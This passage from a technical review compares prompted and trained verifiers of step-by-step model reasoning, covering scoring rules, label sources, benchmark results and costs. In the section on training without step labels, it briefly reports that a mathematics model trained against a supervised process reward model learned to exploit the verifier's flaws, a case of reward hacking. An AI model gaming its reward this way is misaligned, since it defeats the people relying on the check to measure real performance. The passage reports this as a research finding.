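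Fang and colleagues argue that the premise lists are too fragile for loosely written solutions, and their comparison supports this. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 45.6% of sound solutions with the premise method, compared with 80.7% when it saw all the steps accepted so far. It located about the same share of errors either way. Checking in small pieces therefore seems worthwhile for most written reasoning, but hiding the earlier steps from a weak model is risky.

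### Rules for combining verdicts

With plain yes-or-no verdicts, rejecting at the first "no", taking the minimum and multiplying all give the same result. The rules differ once each step has a score between 0 and 1. Consider three chains:

- **A** has ten steps, all with a score of 0.93.
- **B** has four steps, three at 0.99 and one at 0.60.
- **C** has ten steps, nine at 0.99 and one at 0.45.

| | Minimum | Product | Mean | Geometric mean |
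| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | **0.93** | 0.48 | 0.93 | **0.93** |
| B | 0.60 | **0.58** | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.41 | **0.94** | 0.91 |

Each chain ranks first under at least one rule. The product treats the scores as probabilities and estimates the chance that every step is right, so it penalizes long chains. The minimum depends only on the weakest step, whatever the chain's length. With the mean, nine good steps can offset a bad one. The geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product, removes the penalty for length but still drops sharply when one score is very low. Rejecting a chain at its first score below 0.5 would eliminate only C.

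Most of the evidence on these rules comes from trained verifiers. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes the minimum as the typical choice when process reward models pick the best of several answers, and *VersaPRM* (2025) also considers the mean and the last step's score. Lightman and colleagues found that the minimum and the product worked about equally well. But *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that both did poorly for a verifier trained on automatically generated labels, and that rules emphasising the highest scores, including taking the maximum, did much better. One plausible reason is that this verifier's low scores were often noise.

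Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, compared three of the rules directly. A small Qwen model wrote the chains and a trained verifier scored them. Average accuracy over five sets of problems was:

| | Product | Minimum | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vote over 25 chains, weighted by score | 59.4% | 61.1% | 56.9% |
| Beam search | 46.0% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Their own method | 63.1% | 61.7% | 63.3% |

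The choice of rule changed the averages by about four points at most, and no rule was best throughout. How the system used the scores mattered far more. Beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial chains at each step, did worse than taking a single chain with no verifier (47.9%). In one problem about a sequence of numbers, the search kept writing out further terms. Each step was correct and scored about 1.000, but none brought the solution closer. The new method avoids some of this by accepting steps at random, with a probability that also depends on a second model's estimate of whether the chain will reach the right answer.

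The best rule also depends on whether the system is ranking chains or approving them. *AgentV-RL* (2026) averages two verifiers' scores to choose among candidate solutions, but calls a solution correct only if both accept it. False rejections matter less for ranking, because the order hardly changes if they lower every candidate's score by a similar amount. When a system has to approve or reject a single chain, false rejections accumulate across the steps and can lead it to reject a correct chain.

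### Picking the best of 40 chains

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* ranks chains with prompted verifiers. Falcon-40B-Instruct, a 2023 model, both writes the chains and checks them for relevance, arithmetic and logical consistency. The prompts are the same for every dataset, although the arithmetic check runs only on mathematics problems. Each verifier runs several times on a step, and the step's score is the share of runs that accept it.

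A fourth score comes from perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. If *p*₁, …, *p*ₖ are the probabilities that the model gives to the *k* tokens of a step, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*k*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A step whose tokens each have probability ¼ has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Scoring by perplexity therefore favors steps to which the model assigns high probability, and it doesn't require asking the model a question.

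For each verifier, the system takes the geometric mean of the scores over all steps, which the researchers chose as a milder alternative to the minimum. It then takes a weighted mean over the verifiers, with a weight of 2 for perplexity and 1 for each of the others. A geometric mean is 0 if any score is 0, so if a verifier unanimously rejects one step, its score for the entire chain is 0. The chain can still win on mathematics, because each verifier other than perplexity has only a fifth of the total weight there.

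The researchers sampled 40 chains per problem and compared three ways to choose one:

| | Random chain | Lowest perplexity | All verifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 29.23% | 40.50% | 45.94% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 38.78% | 53.50% | 56.36% |
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 41.04% | 58.48% | 62.34% |
| Date understanding | 55.77% | 63.69% | 69.12% |
| CommonsenseQA | 47.91% | 48.81% | 56.79% |
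| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 58.75% | 59.10% | 62.16% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 56.03% | 60.90% | 57.21% |
| Coin flips | 58.67% | 72.80% | 64.02% |
| Last letters of words | 15.68% | 45.00% | 41.64% |

The full system beat a random choice everywhere, by 12.6 points on average, but it beat perplexity alone by only 1.4 points. On GSM8K, perplexity accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The verifiers were more useful for weighting votes. Weighting each chain's vote by its score gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote over the same chains in 78 of 81 comparisons.

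On the last three datasets, adding the checks to perplexity made the choice worse. In the coin problems, some people flip the coin and others don't, and the model has to work out which side is up. The relevance verifier tended to mark down steps in which somebody didn't flip it, although a solver needs that information too. The consistency check alone gave 49.17% accuracy on these problems, well below a random choice. Dropping the relevance check raised accuracy on GSM8K from 45.94% to 48.02% but lowered it on the two other mathematics sets. Scoring only the first two steps of each last-letters chain gave 51.25%, almost ten points more than scoring all of them.

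Eight people also judged steps from three of the datasets. The verifiers' scores correlated positively with these judgments, but only weakly for relevance and consistency. The people often disagreed with one another, which partly explains the weak correlation.

The researchers used a simulation to show how such weak verifiers can help, setting the correlation between a verifier's scores and human scores. With no verifier, the chosen chain was correct 19% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 raised this to 23%, 0.25 to 31% and 0.5 to 48%. When there are many chains to choose from, even a slight preference for good ones improves the average result. However, the simulation counted a chain as correct if more than 75% of its steps were, and its verifier errors were random. A systematic error, like the one about coins, can favor the wrong chain every time. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee a correct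 answer, since more than half of the chains that the system chose on GSM8K still had the wrong one.

### When acting on a verdict pays

A system can also go back to the flagged step and continue from there, instead of choosing among finished chains. Tyen and colleagues tested this by having PaLM 2 rewrite the flagged step at temperature 1, with up to eight attempts to get a different step, and then finish the chain at temperature 0.

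Redoing chains fixes some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. If a share *a* of the original answers is right, rewriting fixes a share *G* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *L* of the right ones, then accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*G* − *aL*,

which is positive only if *a* is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). The table applies this to their results. The first three columns of figures use the true location of the mistake, and the last uses a random one.

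| | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy | Break-even, random location |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.1% | 68% | 43% |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 87% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 76% | 62% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0% | 100% | 54% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 73% | 24% |

Correcting a chain can turn a right answer wrong even when the mistake is located perfectly, because a chain can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. On shuffled objects, correction would raise the accuracy of a model that was right 50% of the time to 68.6%, but lower that of a model that was right 99% of the time to 92.8%. The accuracy above which correction does more harm than good is a rough estimate for each task, since most tasks had only 45 chains with right answers. The 6.7% of right answers lost on shuffled objects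 amounts to three chains out of 45.

As noted earlier, with Tyen and colleagues' simulated verifiers, *G* overtook *L* on most tasks once about 60% to 70% of the locations were right. This threshold does not apply generally. When *G* equals *L*, the break-even accuracy is 50%, so a verifier at the threshold helps only a model that gets fewer than half of its answers right. The threshold also depends on the kind of errors the verifier makes. When the simulated verifiers were wrong about a faulty chain, they usually flagged the wrong step instead of reporting no mistake. When they were wrong about a sound chain, they always flagged a step, so at the threshold they flagged about 30% to 40% of sound chains. A real verifier that was equally accurate but erred by reporting no mistake would spoil fewer right answers and fix fewer wrong ones.

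False rejections accumulate over a chain and can cancel most of the benefit of verification. Suppose a model solves 90% of ten-step problems by sound reasoning, and a verifier flags every wrong chain. Redoing a flagged chain corrects 40% of wrong answers but makes 10% of right ones wrong. If the verifier falsely rejects 5% of sound steps, it also flags 40% of the sound chains. The system then redoes nearly half of all chains, gaining 4.0 points of accuracy from corrected answers and losing 3.6 from spoiled ones. With a false rejection rate of 1% per step, it would lose only 0.9 points.

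## Do trained classifiers do better?

A small model trained to check reasoning steps usually beats the same model when it is only prompted. It rarely beats the strongest prompted models, except on material close to its training data. Some published gains from training shrink when the prompted verifier is given a better prompt.

### Where the labels come from

A trained verifier needs thousands of steps with known verdicts. People can provide these verdicts, and the 800,000 labels that Lightman and colleagues collected, released as PRM800K, are still a common training set. But human labels get very expensive as the mathematics gets harder, as they did for *Hard2Verify*.

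The cheaper method described earlier labels each step using a model's continuations from it, often counting the step as sound if at least one continuation reaches the known answer. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared such labels with human ones and found both faulty steps labelled sound and sound steps labelled faulty. A strong model may recover from a faulty step, as in the ticket problem, and a weak one may fail to reach the answer from a sound step.

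Ding and colleagues adjust for the model's ability by replacing the yes-or-no label with a score on the steps just before an apparent error. The score is the model's success rate from that step divided by its success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the model solves a problem 50% of the time from scratch but 40% of the time from step 3, step 3 gets 0.8. With this and other changes, their verifier's F1 on *ProcessBench* rose from 19.9 to 59.1. The method can't label proofs because they have no final answer to compare.

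Verifiers can also be trained on labels produced by prompting a stronger model. *ScalePRM* and SAFE both do this. Ding and colleagues describe other projects that keep a label derived from continuations only if a large prompted model agrees with it. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to miss the same errors as the prompted model.

The remaining source is a proof checker, a program that tests each step of a formal proof mechanically. *LeanPRM*, discussed below, uses one.

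### An early win for a small classifier

Tyen and colleagues ran one of the first direct comparisons, on the five puzzle tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake. They fine-tuned a small model, PaLM 2 Otter, as a classifier on four tasks at a time and tested it on the fifth, so it was never tested on a kind of puzzle it had trained on. The prompted verifier was the much larger PaLM 2 Unicorn, given three demonstrations. The classifier did better on four of the five tasks.

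However, that comparison used only the prompt that asks one question about the whole chain. The same paper reports Unicorn's accuracy with the two prompts that ask about each step:

| | Trained classifier | Prompted, whole chain | Prompted, each step | Prompted, each step with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word sorting | 22.3% | 11.7% | 16.3% | 14.0% |
| Shuffled objects | 37.7% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
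| Logical deduction | 6.0% | 6.7% | 38.0% | 12.0% |
| Arithmetic | 26.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 23.7% |
| Brackets | 33.6% | 11.0% | 14.4% | 17.9% |
| Average | 25.1% | 13.9% | 23.7% | 24.7% |

The classifier beats the best prompt for each task on three of the five tasks, but it scores 18 points lower on shuffled objects and 32 points lower on logical deduction. This comparison slightly favours prompting, since nobody would know the best prompt for each task without labelled chains. But even if Unicorn reasons about each step on every task, its average is within half a point of the classifier's.

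The trained classifier's wins are also weaker than they look. Its lead on arithmetic is seven chains out of 300. On brackets, the two models seem to have judged different sets of chains. The classifier's score of 33.57% matches 331 correct out of all 986 bracket chains in the collection. No whole number of correct answers out of the 592-chain sample gives that score, whereas the prompted scores fit the sample. In the full set, 336 chains contain no mistake, so a verifier that always answered "no mistake" would have scored higher than the classifier, at 34.1%.

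Unicorn was also at a disadvantage because it had written the chains itself, which Tyen and colleagues warn probably biases its results. GPT-4, which hadn't written them, beat the classifier on all five tasks when it judged each step. The experiment shows that some skill at finding mistakes carries over from one kind of puzzle to another, even in a small model, but not that training beats prompting.

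### Labels from a proof checker

Lean is a language for writing mathematics in which a computer can check every line. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean takes expertise, so few proofs come in both forms. In *LeanPRM*, from October 2026, the researchers got around this by having a model write both versions at once:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of ordinary mathematics with a matching line of Lean. The model gets one attempt and no feedback from Lean, so the mistakes are its own.
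2. Lean checks the lines in order. The steps before the first failure count as sound, and the failing step and all later ones count as faulty.
3. If a line fails, a second model call reads Lean's error message and decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. It may repair the code once.
4. The researchers keep only proofs that pass or that first fail on a mathematical error. The verifier trains on the sentences and their labels and never sees any Lean.

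This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps and no human labelling. A prompted model still affects the labels, because it is used to classify which of the errors Lean reports are mathematical.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to reason about a proof and label every step. The reward for each proof was

0.7*s* + 0.3*v*,

where *v* is 1 if the overall verdict is right and 0 otherwise. On a flawed proof, *s* is the share of sound steps accepted multiplied by the share of faulty steps rejected. On a sound proof, *s* is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise. Suppose the last two of six steps are faulty and the verifier rejects only the last. Then *s* is 1 × ½ and the reward is 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. Accepting everything earns nothing on a flawed proof, so the verifier can't do well by being lenient.

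The main test, LeanPRM-Bench, has 100 sound and 100 flawed proofs. A verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly, which here amounts to finding the exact first error or accepting a sound proof. The other columns give balanced accuracy on whole solutions for *Hard2Verify* and IMO-GradingBench, and F1 for *ProcessBench*:

| | LeanPRM-Bench | *Hard2Verify* | *ProcessBench* | IMO-GradingBench |
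| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 83.2 |

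The untrained model did no better on LeanPRM-Bench than accepting every proof, which would score 50. Training on Lean labels raised its score to 74.7, above Claude Sonnet 5 and just below GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a strong result for such a small model, but the test proofs come from the same process, and the same Claude models, as its training data. On IMO-GradingBench, where people graded the proofs, the prompted models score 14 to 19 points higher than the trained model.

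Each set of labels helps most on material similar to its own. The model trained on PRM800K scores 83.0 on *ProcessBench*, close to the best prompted models and above GPT-5.6 Sol. Training on Lean labels added almost nothing there. The researchers think this is largely because *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid, while Lean stops at any step it can't justify. They haven't tested this explanation.

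Training a model to solve problems did not work as a substitute for training it to check solutions. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B for the same number of updates but rewarded it for right answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on such problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, while its score on LeanPRM-Bench rose only from 48.2 to 48.3.

### Was the untrained model a fair baseline?

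On *Hard2Verify*, the untrained Qwen3-4B has a balanced accuracy of 37.1%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This is probably because *LeanPRM* counts an unreadable reply as wrong, so part of the improvement from training comes from learning to answer in the right format.

The results for Qwen3-8B, the next size up, suggest that this matters a lot. With the *LeanPRM* prompt, it scored 52.4 on *Hard2Verify* before training and 66.7 after. But when Pandit and colleagues tested the untrained model on the same 200 solutions, with their own prompt and up to 32,000 tokens of output, it scored 77.6. Changing the setup therefore raised this model's score more than training did. That may not be true on other benchmarks, and a trained verifier may still be easier to use if it reliably gives readable answers.

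### How good are the Lean labels?

The researchers had Claude Opus 5 check a sample of proofs without showing it the labels. It disputed only 1 of the 52 proofs labelled sound, but it found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled flawed.

To find the source of these disagreements, the researchers showed Opus 5 more of the steps that Lean had rejected, 30 for each of six kinds of error. Four kinds mostly reflect trouble with the code, such as applying a library theorem in the wrong form. Opus 5 judged 103 of those 120 steps sound, and the researchers removed all proofs with these four kinds of error. They kept the two largest mathematical kinds, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, although Opus 5 judged 26 of those 60 steps sound too. *LeanPRM* attributes this mostly to correct steps whose Lean line failed for formal reasons.

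If the 100 flawed proofs in LeanPRM-Bench have the same problem, about 43 of their labels are wrong, and a perfect verifier would score only about 78. The best models may then be close to the highest score a verifier can get by judging correctly, and a verifier could score much higher only by learning the labels' mistakes. This estimate is rough because it is based on 60 steps and a single prompted judge.

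This affects how to interpret the 26 proofs that all four prompted models mislabelled in one run. A version of the 4B verifier with longer training and partly different data labelled 8 of the 26 correctly, but it mislabelled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four prompted models got right. The published examples are only weak evidence that it got those 8 right by catching errors that much larger models miss.

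One of them concerns the theorem that any 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 23 include four whose product is a fourth power. The proof sorts the numbers by which of the nine possible primes divide them an odd number of times. This gives 2⁹ = 512 groups, and any two numbers from the same group multiply to a perfect square. Step 5 is an argument that any *n* such numbers contain at least (*n* − 512)/2 separate pairs whose product is a perfect square. Lean and the trained verifier both rejected step 5. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6.

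The argument in step 5 looks sound as written. While more than 512 numbers remain, two of them must share a group, so one can set that pair aside and repeat. The error seems to be in step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Two pairs can share a root, since 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 are both 4². The Lean code already counts by roots in step 5, which would explain why it failed there. So Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol probably found the faulty step, though the benchmark marked them wrong.

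In another example, a proof stops before reaching its conclusion. Its last step only names a sum, and the dataset by convention labels the last step of an unfinished proof as faulty. The trained verifier had learned this convention, but the prompt doesn't mention it, and every other model accepted all 19 steps. One more sentence in the prompt might have fixed this, but the paper doesn't test it.

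The opposite happened in a third example, where a proof of an inequality used an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient. All four prompted models caught the error, but the trained verifier accepted the proof.

### Away from the training data

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large discriminative PRM, had an F1 of 78.3 for locating the first error on *ProcessBench*, the best result at the time. Pandit and colleagues found that it scored 37.3 on the same task on *Hard2Verify*. They point out that PRMs tend to measure whether a step could lead to a correct short answer, and most *Hard2Verify* problems don't have short answers.

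The fall may say less about training than it seems to, because prompted models of the same period, such as Llama 3.3 70B, did badly as well. The results on *Hard2Verify* also allow a comparison between trained and prompted models of the same size and generation:

| | Every step, balanced accuracy | First error, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained | 55.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted | 56.0 | 16.4 |
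| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained | 57.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 48.8 | 16.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, prompted | 75.2 | 45.3 |

At both sizes, the trained verifier scored about twice as high as the prompted one at locating errors, even on this unfamiliar material. The prompted gpt-oss-20B did better than all of them. It reasons at length before answering, while these PRMs output a number immediately. On hard proofs, reasoning before answering seems to matter more than training or model size.

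### Training a model that reasons

If reasoning helps that much, it makes sense to train a verifier to reason. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with very little data in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They had QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if its verdict on every step matched the human label, and they dropped very long ones. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which cover about 8,000 labelled steps, and fine-tuned several reasoning models on them to produce verifiers called ThinkPRM.

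The table gives F1 on the *ProcessBench* solutions to problems from OlympiadBench. The prompted models had to say whether the whole solution was correct, so the scores aren't comparable with those for locating the first error. For two of the models, the researchers also tried a prompt that asks for the first bad step before the overall verdict:

| | Prompted, overall verdict | Prompted, first bad step, then verdict | After training |
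| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | not reported | 76.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | not reported | 73.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 77.7 | 87.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 65.4 | 73.1 |

Training improved every model, and it greatly improved the smallest. Before training, about half of the smallest model's replies contained no readable verdict. In some, the model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, and in others it tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution. After training, the share without a readable verdict fell to 1.4%.

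For the larger models, the better prompt reduced the trained version's lead over the prompted version, by about a third with the 14B model and about two-thirds with QwQ-32B-Preview.

Khalifa and colleagues also built a discriminative PRM from the same 14B model, using all of PRM800K, or about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points of F1 on *ProcessBench* with about 8,000 labels, roughly 1% as many. A plausible reason is that the base model could already reason about mathematics, so ThinkPRM mainly had to learn to apply that ability to checking. The discriminative PRM couldn't write out reasoning, so it had to learn the verdicts from the labels alone. The count of 8,000 is slightly low because it excludes the human labels used to identify the critiques the researchers threw away.

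ThinkPRM also did better than the discriminative PRM outside mathematics. When the verifiers helped to choose among many candidate answers, the answers chosen with ThinkPRM's help were correct more often, by 8 percentage points on physics questions and 4.5 on programming problems. But the test sets were small, so these leads amount to about seven of 86 physics questions and nine of 200 programming problems.

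### Do trained verifiers also accept too much?

The reward in *LeanPRM* discourages leniency, but many trained verifiers have no such protection. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compared four trained verifiers with GPT-4o on *PRMBench*:

| | Sound steps accepted | Faulty steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 63.0% |
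| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 58.4% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 67.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% | 70.6% |

Three of the four trained verifiers accept about half or more of the faulty steps. The fourth, GenPRM, instead rejects nearly half of the sound steps. GPT-4o, which is much larger and was not trained for the task, has the best balanced accuracy.

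Agrawal and colleagues blame the training data for the leniency. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually contains many good steps. A verifier trained on one step at a time can therefore do quite well by accepting most of them. They trained on pairs instead, rewarding the verifier for scoring a correct step above an incorrect one at the same point in a solution. To get harder examples without new labels, they also used later steps from the same solution as wrong answers, since a step can be true but come too early. The share of faulty steps accepted on *PRMBench* fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, which is a big improvement but still nearly half.

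### Training without step labels

Gadetsky and colleagues train a verifier without any labels. They start with the plus-and-minus method described earlier, which scores each possible position for the first error. They put several marked solutions into one prompt, so that each acts as a demonstration for those after it, and score the whole set of positions together. They then train a PRM to choose sets of positions that get high scores. Both the PRM and the model that scores it start from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so the model is in effect trained on its own scores.

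This approach fails when every solution in the prompt has its error marked at the same position. The model copies the pattern and gives the set a high score, even if the marks are wrong. The same tendency to copy labels affected early GPT-3 prompts, and the researchers had to add a correction for it.

The trained PRM had an average F1 of 48.4 over the four parts of *ProcessBench*, compared with 37.2 for the same model scoring each solution separately. However, the prompted Qwen3-4B in *LeanPRM* scored 74.3 on the same benchmark. Qwen3-4B had a large advantage because it is newer and reasons first, but the result suggests that a better base model can help more than this kind of training.

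The unsupervised PRM did better in use. When it chose the best of eight solutions, it was right 60.1% of the time, while eight published PRMs trained with labels or known answers scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. This test barely separates the verifiers, so it's weak evidence that labels don't matter. When a supervised PRM built in the same way was used as the reward in reinforcement learning, a 7B mathematics model learned to exploit its flaws within 50 training steps, and the run collapsed. With the unsupervised PRM as the reward, the same model finished training without any sign of this. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't fully explained why.

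### When is training worth it?

With a few hundred labelled steps, choosing and testing a prompt makes more sense than training a model. A few thousand can be enough to train a model that already reasons well, as ThinkPRM shows. A discriminative PRM seems to need far more, and one trained on 712,000 labels still performed worse than ThinkPRM. Label quality also matters. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered critiques only by whether the overall verdict matched the final answer, they kept nearly twice as many (128,000 rather than 65,000), but the verifier trained on them was substantially worse.

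Training a verifier works well when the task stays the same. The model trained on PRM800K did best on *ProcessBench*, and the one trained on Lean labels did best on LeanPRM-Bench, partly because each had learned the definition of an error used in its dataset. If that definition changes, someone has to relabel the data and retrain the model, whereas a prompted verifier may need only a new sentence in its instructions. More training data can also make a verifier more specialized. When Khalifa and colleagues increased ThinkPRM's training set from 1,000 to 65,000 critiques, it got better at mathematics but somewhat worse on other subjects.

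Small models have the most to gain from training, since many can't reliably follow the checking instructions without it. But training doesn't make up for weak mathematical ability. Qwen3-0.6B rose from 22.7 to 54.0 on LeanPRM-Bench, only slightly above the 50 it would get by accepting everything. Qwen3-8B gained 29 points on the same benchmark, but its scores on *ProcessBench* and *PRMBench* changed by less than half a point.

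Prompting is the better default for a designer who can use a leading commercial model, unless the task is narrow and has plenty of labels. Training is probably worth the effort if the designer has to use a small open model. Its effect on the strongest models is less clear, because all of these studies trained models with 72 billion parameters or fewer and used the commercial ones only with prompts.

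## What does checking cost?

A prompted verifier costs little to set up, but every verdict costs money. A discriminative PRM needs labels, training and a machine to run on, after which each verdict costs almost nothing. Which is cheaper depends mainly on how many steps there are to judge. Both need a few hundred labelled steps for testing, so the comparisons below leave that cost out.

### The price of a prompted verdict

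A verifier that judges *n* steps on *k* constraints, with *m* votes on each, makes *n* × *k* × *m* calls. Each call pays for everything the model reads and everything it writes:

cost = *nkm* × [*a*(*I* + *D* + *X*) + *bR*].

Here *I*, *D* and *X* are the lengths in tokens of the instruction, the demonstrations and the context (the question, the earlier steps and the step to check). *R* is the length of the reply, including any reasoning, and *a* and *b* are the prices of reading and writing one token.

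Checking ten steps against four constraints, with five votes on each check, takes 200 calls. If the instruction takes 300 tokens, four demonstrations take 300 each, and the context averages 500, the model reads 2,000 tokens per call. Prices vary between models and change often, so this example uses round figures of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

Most of that prompt is the same in every call. A model's calculations on the start of a prompt don't depend on what comes later, so a provider can store them and reuse them for the next prompt that begins with the same text. Assume that reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. If the instruction and demonstrations stay fixed, the 200 calls cost:

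| Reply | No reuse | Reused prefix | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One word | $0.40 | $0.13 | 67% |
| 500 tokens of reasoning | $0.90 | $0.63 | 30% |
| 5,000 tokens of reasoning | $5.40 | $5.13 | 5% |

(The first call with each of the four prompts pays full price, which adds about half a cent.)

Reusing the start of the prompt saves a lot when the model replies with only a verdict, but very little when it reasons at length, because most of the cost then comes from generating the output. Reuse also requires the prompts to match from the first token. Choosing new demonstrations for each step, as Liu and colleagues proposed for question answering, would leave only the instruction to reuse and raise the cost of the one-word verifier from $0.13 to $0.35.

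The number of tokens processed grows faster than the length of the chain, because each step is checked along with all the earlier ones. If the question takes 170 tokens and each step takes 60, the average context is 500 tokens for a ten-step chain and 3,200 for a hundred-step chain. The longer chain also needs ten times as many calls, so if no computation is reused between calls, the model processes 64 times as many question and step tokens.

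Voting is the easiest cost to cut. Gains mostly level off after three to five votes. A verifier that uses a majority of five can collect votes one at a time and stop when three agree, which gives the same verdict as collecting all five. When each vote has a 90% chance of going the same way, this takes 3.3 votes on average. That saves a third of the money but takes longer than running the votes in parallel.

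### Several checks in one call

Another way to save is to ask about several requirements in one call, so that the model reads the material only once. Peng and colleagues tested this with six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. On research reports, accuracy changed slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others. On coding trajectories, every model lost accuracy, often by more than ten points, once a call contained four or five requirements.

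Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to having to make several decisions from the same long record, with the evidence spread across tool calls, edits and repairs. Formatting may also have contributed. A batched reply has to list every requirement's identifier with its verdict, and they assigned random verdicts when their software couldn't read a reply. They don't report how often this happened.

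For long material, prefix reuse can provide most of the same saving without batching. Their coding prompt puts the trajectory first and the requirement near the end, so separate calls about one trajectory share almost all their text. At the prices assumed above, reading an average trajectory of 49,400 tokens costs:

- $0.25 for five separate calls without reuse
- $0.07 for five separate calls with reuse
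- $0.05 for one call with all five requirements

Saving the last two cents is hardly worth losing ten points of accuracy. Batching also saves money on output if the model writes less reasoning in total, but that may be part of why it becomes less accurate.

A single reasoning step is much shorter than either kind of document in RuVerBench, so batching four constraints on one step may do less harm. Of the two kinds, the research reports are more like reasoning steps, but a designer should still test batching on the steps themselves.

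### When does training become cheaper?

A discriminative PRM processes a solution in one pass and generates no text. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed a trained verifier with 1.5 billion parameters that gives each solution a single score. It scored 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. If the GPU rents for $3 an hour, scoring all 32 costs about a seventh of a cent. A PRM of the same size that scores every step would cost about the same, since it also needs only one pass per solution.

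The main expense is usually the labels. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours to label *Hard2Verify*, or at least 16 minutes per step. RuVerBench took about 500 hours for 2,458 labels, which Peng and colleagues estimate at $24,500, or about $10 per label, using an American rate of $49 an hour. Both are test sets, which justify more care than training data. But even at one minute per label, the 800,000 labels in PRM800K would take over 13,000 hours, and at the pace of *Hard2Verify*, about 215,000 hours.

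Automatic labels take much less work to produce. Montgomery and colleagues trained on 11,420 problems, each with solutions from ten models, and had a program check the final answers. Training took one pass through the data on four GPUs. But checking final answers only labels whole solutions. To label each step of a ten-step solution by sampling eight continuations per step, a model has to write 80 continuations.

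If training costs *F* to set up, and a verdict costs *u* with prompting and *t* with the trained verifier, training becomes cheaper after

*F* / (*u* − *t*)

verdicts. The table treats *t* as zero and counts one verdict for each step and constraint, however many votes it takes. It assumes prefix reuse, and $5,000 for engineering and computing on top of any human labels. The human labels cost $10 each in the second row, and one minute each at $49 an hour in the third.

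| Set-up | One call, one word | Five votes, 500 tokens each | Five votes, 5,000 tokens each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels from a prompted model ($5,000) | 7.6 million | 320,000 | 39,000 |
| 10,000 expert labels ($105,000) | 160 million | 6.7 million | 820,000 |
| 800,000 quick human labels ($658,000) | 1 billion | 42 million | 5.1 million |

A ten-step chain with four constraints needs 40 verdicts, so 320,000 verdicts would cover about 8,000 chains. A company that checks reasoning constantly could reach that number quickly, but a research project may never reach it, which supports DeepEdit's decision not to train classifiers, at least on cost. The third row matters less than it seems because PRM800K is already public, so nobody checking ordinary mathematics has to pay for it again.

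Hosting costs can change whether a trained verifier is cheaper than a prompted one. A GPU reserved around the clock at $3 an hour costs $2,160 a month, even if it has nothing to score. The same money would buy about 137,000 prompted verdicts with five votes and 500 tokens of reasoning each. Below that monthly volume, a trained verifier on a reserved GPU costs more than prompting, so it makes sense to rent the GPU only when there is a batch of work.

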